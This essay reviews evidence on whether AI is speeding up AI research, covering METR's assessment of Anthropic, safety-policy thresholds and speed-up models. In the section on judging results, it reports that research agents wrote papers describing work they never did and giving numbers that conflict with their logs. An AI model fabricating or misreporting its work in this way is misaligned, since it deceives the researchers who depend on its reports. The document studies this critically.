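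An earlier system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, did better by the more ordinary standard of peer review. Reviewers at an academic meeting scored one of three papers it wrote high enough for acceptance. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluation, thinks peer review is an unreliable measure of quality, especially for AI research. That worry is reasonable, though it would also apply to human papers.

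The largest study of the quality of AI-generated ideas covers sciences other than machine learning. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports on 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Language models derived ideas from each scientist's own papers, and the scientist rated the ideas' novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said whether they would adopt them. Models that reason before answering proposed a wider range of ideas than models that don't, so more capable models did better on range. But no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect doesn't exist), whereas people propose them more freely.

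In the same study, the best general models agreed only weakly with the experts about which ideas were good. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' ratings. It did up to 27% better than the leading models at this task and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Here a modest amount of specific training helped more than a large advantage in general capability, as Hanson would have expected. Judging ideas in machine-learning research may be different, because they are often inexpensive to test.

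### Judging whether a result is real

Agents often write papers that their own records contradict. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test built with scientists at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. Each scientist contributed an unpublished idea for following up a paper and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers on subjects from plasma physics to scientific machine learning.

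None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most commonly because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with its records. A reader who saw only the finished papers could easily miss these problems because the papers looked like ordinary follow-ups.

Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity check, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). So all 21 papers that passed came from those three agents, which wrote 45 between them, a pass rate of 47%. If every agent had had the same 16% chance of passing with each paper, an agent would fail all 15 times only about 8% of the time, yet six of the nine did. Some agents are evidently much better than others at reporting accurately, and developers could probably improve this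 skill without making the model better at science.

Fabrication is easier to fix than poor judgement, because a program can compare a paper's numbers with the experiment's logs. The CRUX system caught its own fabrications and didn't exploit flaws in its tests, but its simulated peer review was too lenient about the conclusions.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested research agents with a second model as an automated reviewer, and with reviewers that could also examine the agents' code and results. It concludes that the automated reviewer can't be trusted by itself and that computing power isn't what limits the agents.

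Models are better at the narrower task of judging whether a small gain might be luck. In Prime Intellect's contest, the stronger models recognised this possibility and repeated borderline experiments. The target was fixed and the amount of noise was known, so the question was purely statistical, whereas no formula can determine whether an experiment tests its intended hypothesis.

None of this gives a correlation between general capability and research judgement. When every paper fails, as in *Into the Unknown*, the scores do not vary, so they cannot be correlated with a general capability index. A stronger model might be much closer to success and still score zero.

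### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use verifiable tasks, and models have improved at those quickly. The CRUX reviewers' rejections suggest that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, rising scores on verifiable tasks are a poor basis for forecasting when AI will automate research.

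One would expect such a gap because reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and a program can score millions of attempts at code or mathematics but very few research plans. Training on checkable tasks helps with related tasks, but in the experiments described earlier the benefit shrank in less familiar fields.

The gap can appear even within a single piece of work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes code that often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The task was the same in both cases, so the difference can't be due to open-ended tasks being harder. The tests didn't cover some of what a reviewer wants, such as code that other people can maintain. However, the agents in that report were much weaker than current ones.

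Showing that the gap is growing takes more evidence than showing that it exists. CRUX has published only one round of research results, and at least two are needed to show a trend. The model it tested, Opus 4.8, was also well behind the leading models by then, including in Prime Intellect's contest. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models and software, which could settle whether AI systems are improving more slowly at open-ended research.

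The boundary between the two kinds of task can also shift. With ratings from thousands of scientists, a small model could learn to predict the quality of an idea. If developers collect enough expert opinions about research plans, they can train models on those plans too, at least to the extent that the experts agree.

The most serious evidence against the pessimistic view comes from AI developers' own research. Building a better model is an open-ended task, and AI appears to be helping Anthropic do it faster.

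### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but didn't pay METR.

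METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

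Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single sudden jump with otherwise no change in the rate of progress, though someone who looked only at the company's public models could see that pattern.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI help accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is the part of the assessment that matters most here, and the hardest for an outsider to check, because METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

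Readers can judge the size of the acceleration from the public scores, but the redactions mean they have to trust METR's judgement about the cause. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong. METR had seen the evidence and was free to disclose where its findings depended on material it couldn't print.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has proposed a different cause in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were still weak. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor a year later, perhaps only because Anthropic adopted the same training method later than OpenAI.

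This explains why each company sped up once, and why the industry's overall pace didn't double twice. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, which leaves some room for this explanation. Both explanations could be partly right, if the new training method started the acceleration and AI help sustained it. A second acceleration in 2027 would favour METR's explanation, since a one-time change of method gives no reason to expect another.

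Even if METR is right about the cause, its result doesn't rule out a large gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work. The AECI mostly measures tasks with clear answers, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) counts among the assessment's important limits. Anthropic's staff still choose much of what to try, and in April 2026 the company described its AI-driven acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". A model that can't write an acceptable paper alone can still make a company's research much faster if people supply the judgement.

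The assessment weakens a conclusion that some readers might draw from CRUX, that AI must master open-ended research before it can speed up AI development. It doesn't show that the models have mastered open-ended research.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from extra computing power.

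Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2 times. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

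In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thinks the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". With so much uncertainty, a central estimate of 1.97 is no real evidence that the true figure is below 2.

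In November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Either basis is enough under the policy, so the choice didn't change whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in practice. But Anthropic has committed only to a forecast, which the performance of its current models can neither confirm nor refute, so the announcement adds little independent evidence that today's models have doubled the pace of research.

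### Experiments with people

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. The raw results show some evidence of a speed-up, but METR (2026) warns that they are unreliable. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made the hours they recorded for each task unreliable. METR believes AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

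The participants in the early trial were software developers. Machine-learning researchers also spend time waiting for training runs and interpreting the results, so the trial's figure can't be applied to AI research in late 2026. But the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to be wary of people's own estimates.

Trials have also become harder to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving everyone AI but randomly assigning an older or newer model to each project. Fewer developers would refuse to take part, and the results would bear more directly on whether greater general capability makes research faster.

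### From faster parts to a faster whole

Suppose that AI speeds up a share p of a project by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the faster part now takes p/s, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 60% of the work becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, which makes it 2.2 times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

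| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once AI does the engineering quickly, speeding it up further helps very little. If engineering takes 60% of research time, making it a hundred times as fast rather than ten times raises the overall speedup only from 2.2 to 2.5 times. Extending AI's help to choosing and interpreting experiments would do far more. A model could therefore score far higher on engineering tests and hardly change the pace of research.

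The formula understates the gain when people reorganise their work around the tool, as they do in practice, because it assumes they keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. A researcher who used to think for a week before writing one expensive experiment might now have an agent write ten rough versions and see which works. AI hasn't made the thinking any faster, but the project needs less of it. A team can also run several projects at once while agents work overnight.

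It can also overstate the gain, because someone has the added work of checking what the agents produce. If checking takes a tenth of the project's original time, the gain drops from 2.2 to about 1.8. Checking could take much longer if agents fabricate results as often as they did in *Into the Unknown*.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, considered researchers who used to spend half their time coding. If each project still needed a fixed amount of code, infinitely fast coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and so write only twice as much code. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers now use more code per project, whether or not all of it is useful.

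Kwa replaces the fixed proportions with a standard formula from economics, in which research output is

(amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Extra code always helps in this formula, but each addition helps less than the one before. With β at 0.5, eight times as much code and no change in the other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8.

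He also tried a more general formula, in which code and other work can replace each other more or less easily.

| How easily code replaces other work | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The numbers in brackets are elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily code can replace other work. The overall speed-up barely changes with them because the eightfold increase in code is already known. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers will have moved their time from coding to everything else, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce that much code. If it can, they will have spent more time coding, and a smaller coding speed-up is enough to explain the increase.

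This assumes the new lines of code are worth as much as the old ones, but researchers may write some code because it has become easy or enjoyable. In METR's early trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though that figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps most with unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, excluding any help with non-coding work. He notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

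Faster researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that progress grows with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Researchers who work 2.83 times as fast would then make progress 1.77 times as fast, and they would need to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

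Cotra estimates that METR's doubling in the pace of progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If each contributed half of past progress and training runs kept growing at the old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace of improvement in methods through labour alone would take 3², or nine, times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the required speed-up at four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

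Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to support Cotra's figure, but METR's trial found this kind of self-report to be misleading.

Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the assumptions behind them. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's acceleration, it has raised the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7, which by Greenblatt's rule requires researchers to work only 2.7 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's estimate from the code and far from Cotra's estimate of ten times. There isn't yet enough public evidence to tell which is more accurate.

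METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but not against the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Anthropic's progress is not yet fast enough to test the moderate view.
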